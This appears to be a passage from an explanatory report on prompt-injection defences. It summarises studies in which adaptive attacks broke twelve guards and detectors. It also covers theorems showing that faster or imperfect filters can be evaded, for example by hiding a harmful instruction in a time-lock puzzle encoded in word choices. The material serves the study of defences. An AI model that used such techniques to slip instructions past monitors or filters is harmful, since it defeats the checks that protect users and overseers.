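The attacks used existing methods, including automated search, reinforcement learning and human trial and error. The more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded in every case tested. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of those cases.

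These rates don't contradict the much lower ones from the public competition, because the two sets measure different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could eventually get through, so their rates are closer to Gray Swan's share of broken scenarios than to its share of successful attempts. They gave their attacks large computing budgets and, for the detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. The hotel owner may have neither. Nasr and colleagues' rates also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% is only weak evidence that it is the best of the twelve.

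The 0.4% figure for two layers is also unreliable against adaptive attacks, because it assumes that attacks come from a fixed collection, some of which happen to defeat each layer. An adaptive attacker searches for a text that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues combined several guards and report that their attacks still got past the model and every detector, though they give no separate success rate for the combinations. Many successful texts looked like routine business messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much legitimate material. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

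Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences keeps untrusted text away from the model that can use the tools. The results are therefore evidence about prompts, training and detection, but provide little evidence about restricted channels.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Nasr and colleagues broke particular defences but did not show whether a better filter could succeed. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter can succeed if it runs significantly faster than the model. They consider only faster filters because a company with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model. They also assume that the filter can query the model during training but cannot access its internal workings, that there are many possible harmless prompts, and that the filter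 must accept nearly all of them.

According to the theorem, for any source of such harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of hostile prompts such that the hostile prompts make the model produce harmful output, but every filter significantly faster than the model fails to distinguish them from the harmless ones.

The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one type, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number *M* each time. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more computers does not help. The maker knows the two prime factors of *M* and can take a shortcut. For example, let *M* be 77 and the starting number 2. Squaring ten times gives the remainder of 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is 16. Somebody who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1)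 = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. Nobody knows a fast way to find the factors when *M* is large enough.

The attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in an ordinary prompt through word choices that barely affect the meaning. A prompt with 40 places where either of two words would do can carry 40 bits. Because the puzzle's bits look random, the prompt looks like any other. The model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, and follows the instruction. A filter that runs for less time than the puzzle takes to solve cannot detect the instruction.

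Ball and colleagues also show that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter slower than the model fails, provided that it runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation. Another theorem covers filters that check a model's output, as the travel company's guard does. For every model, there is a second model and a standard of harm by which all the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This applies only where harm is difficult to judge, as it might be in a subtly discriminatory business plan but would not be in a fraudulent link to a known address. A further theorem shows that filters that rewrite prompts fail if their edits are too light to remove a hidden watermark, which is a reason to doubt that cautious paraphrasing is a complete defence.

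All of these theorems prove that troublesome models exist, but none proves that any model on the market is one, and the model in the main proof is deliberately contrived. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their proof supports only the narrower claim that no such filter works for every possible model. The proof sets no minimum error rate for a filter on ordinary traffic. It also may not apply when the reader is as powerful as the generator, or when the checked text has a restricted format, such as a choice from eight hotels, which carries only three bits and so has no room for a puzzle.

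### Rules that no guard can enforce exactly

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask whether a guard with unlimited computing power could be perfect. They define a policy as a set *B* of forbidden texts, and a guard as a program that always finishes and answers "block" or "pass". An *exact* guard blocks every text in *B* and passes every other text. They assume that the generator could produce any finite text in response to some prompt.

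In a theorem published in November, they showed that an exact guard exists if and only if *B* is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always determine correctly whether a text belongs to *B*. If *B* is decidable, the guard can run that algorithm. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, anyone can check whether a text is forbidden by trying prompts and random settings in order until the generator produces the text, then looking at the guard's verdict. This procedure always finishes and is always right, so *B* is decidable.

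A guard can always check whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever cancel a customer's booking. For any computation, an attacker could write a program that runs it and cancels a booking if it finishes. A perfect guard would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it in general.

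For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list them and correct each answer to get an exact guard, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes may still rarely make one in practice, because the mistakes could all be on texts that almost nobody writes. Amer and colleagues prove that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks a permitted one as rarely as desired. This guard passes only the texts on a long enough list of common permitted texts. The proof does not give a general method for making that list, and an attacker will not keep to the usual pattern of use.

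They give a simple bound for that case. Suppose a share α of uses comes from attackers, each such use gets a forbidden text past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. The expected loss per use is then at least α · σ · λ, however small the guard's average error. With invented values of one attack in 1,000 uses, a success rate of 0.5% and a loss of 1,000 euros per success, a million uses would cost at least 5,000 euros on average. If adaptive attacks raised the success rate to 90%, this minimum would rise to 900,000 euros.

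The theorem does not show that prompt injection itself is undecidable. Amer and colleagues do prove undecidability for messages to an idealised recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that an agent that reads documents and sometimes obeys them is not such a recipient.

The theorem also does not rule out exact protection when formats or actions are restricted. A generator with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists, although finding it may be impractical. Software that monitors a running system can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided that it observes every action and can stop each one in time. The travel company could therefore guarantee that its reader never cancels a booking without the customer's confirmation, even though no guard could always predict from a program's text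 whether the program would try to do so.

Such a guarantee covers only the rule as written, so a false value in a permitted format can still get through.
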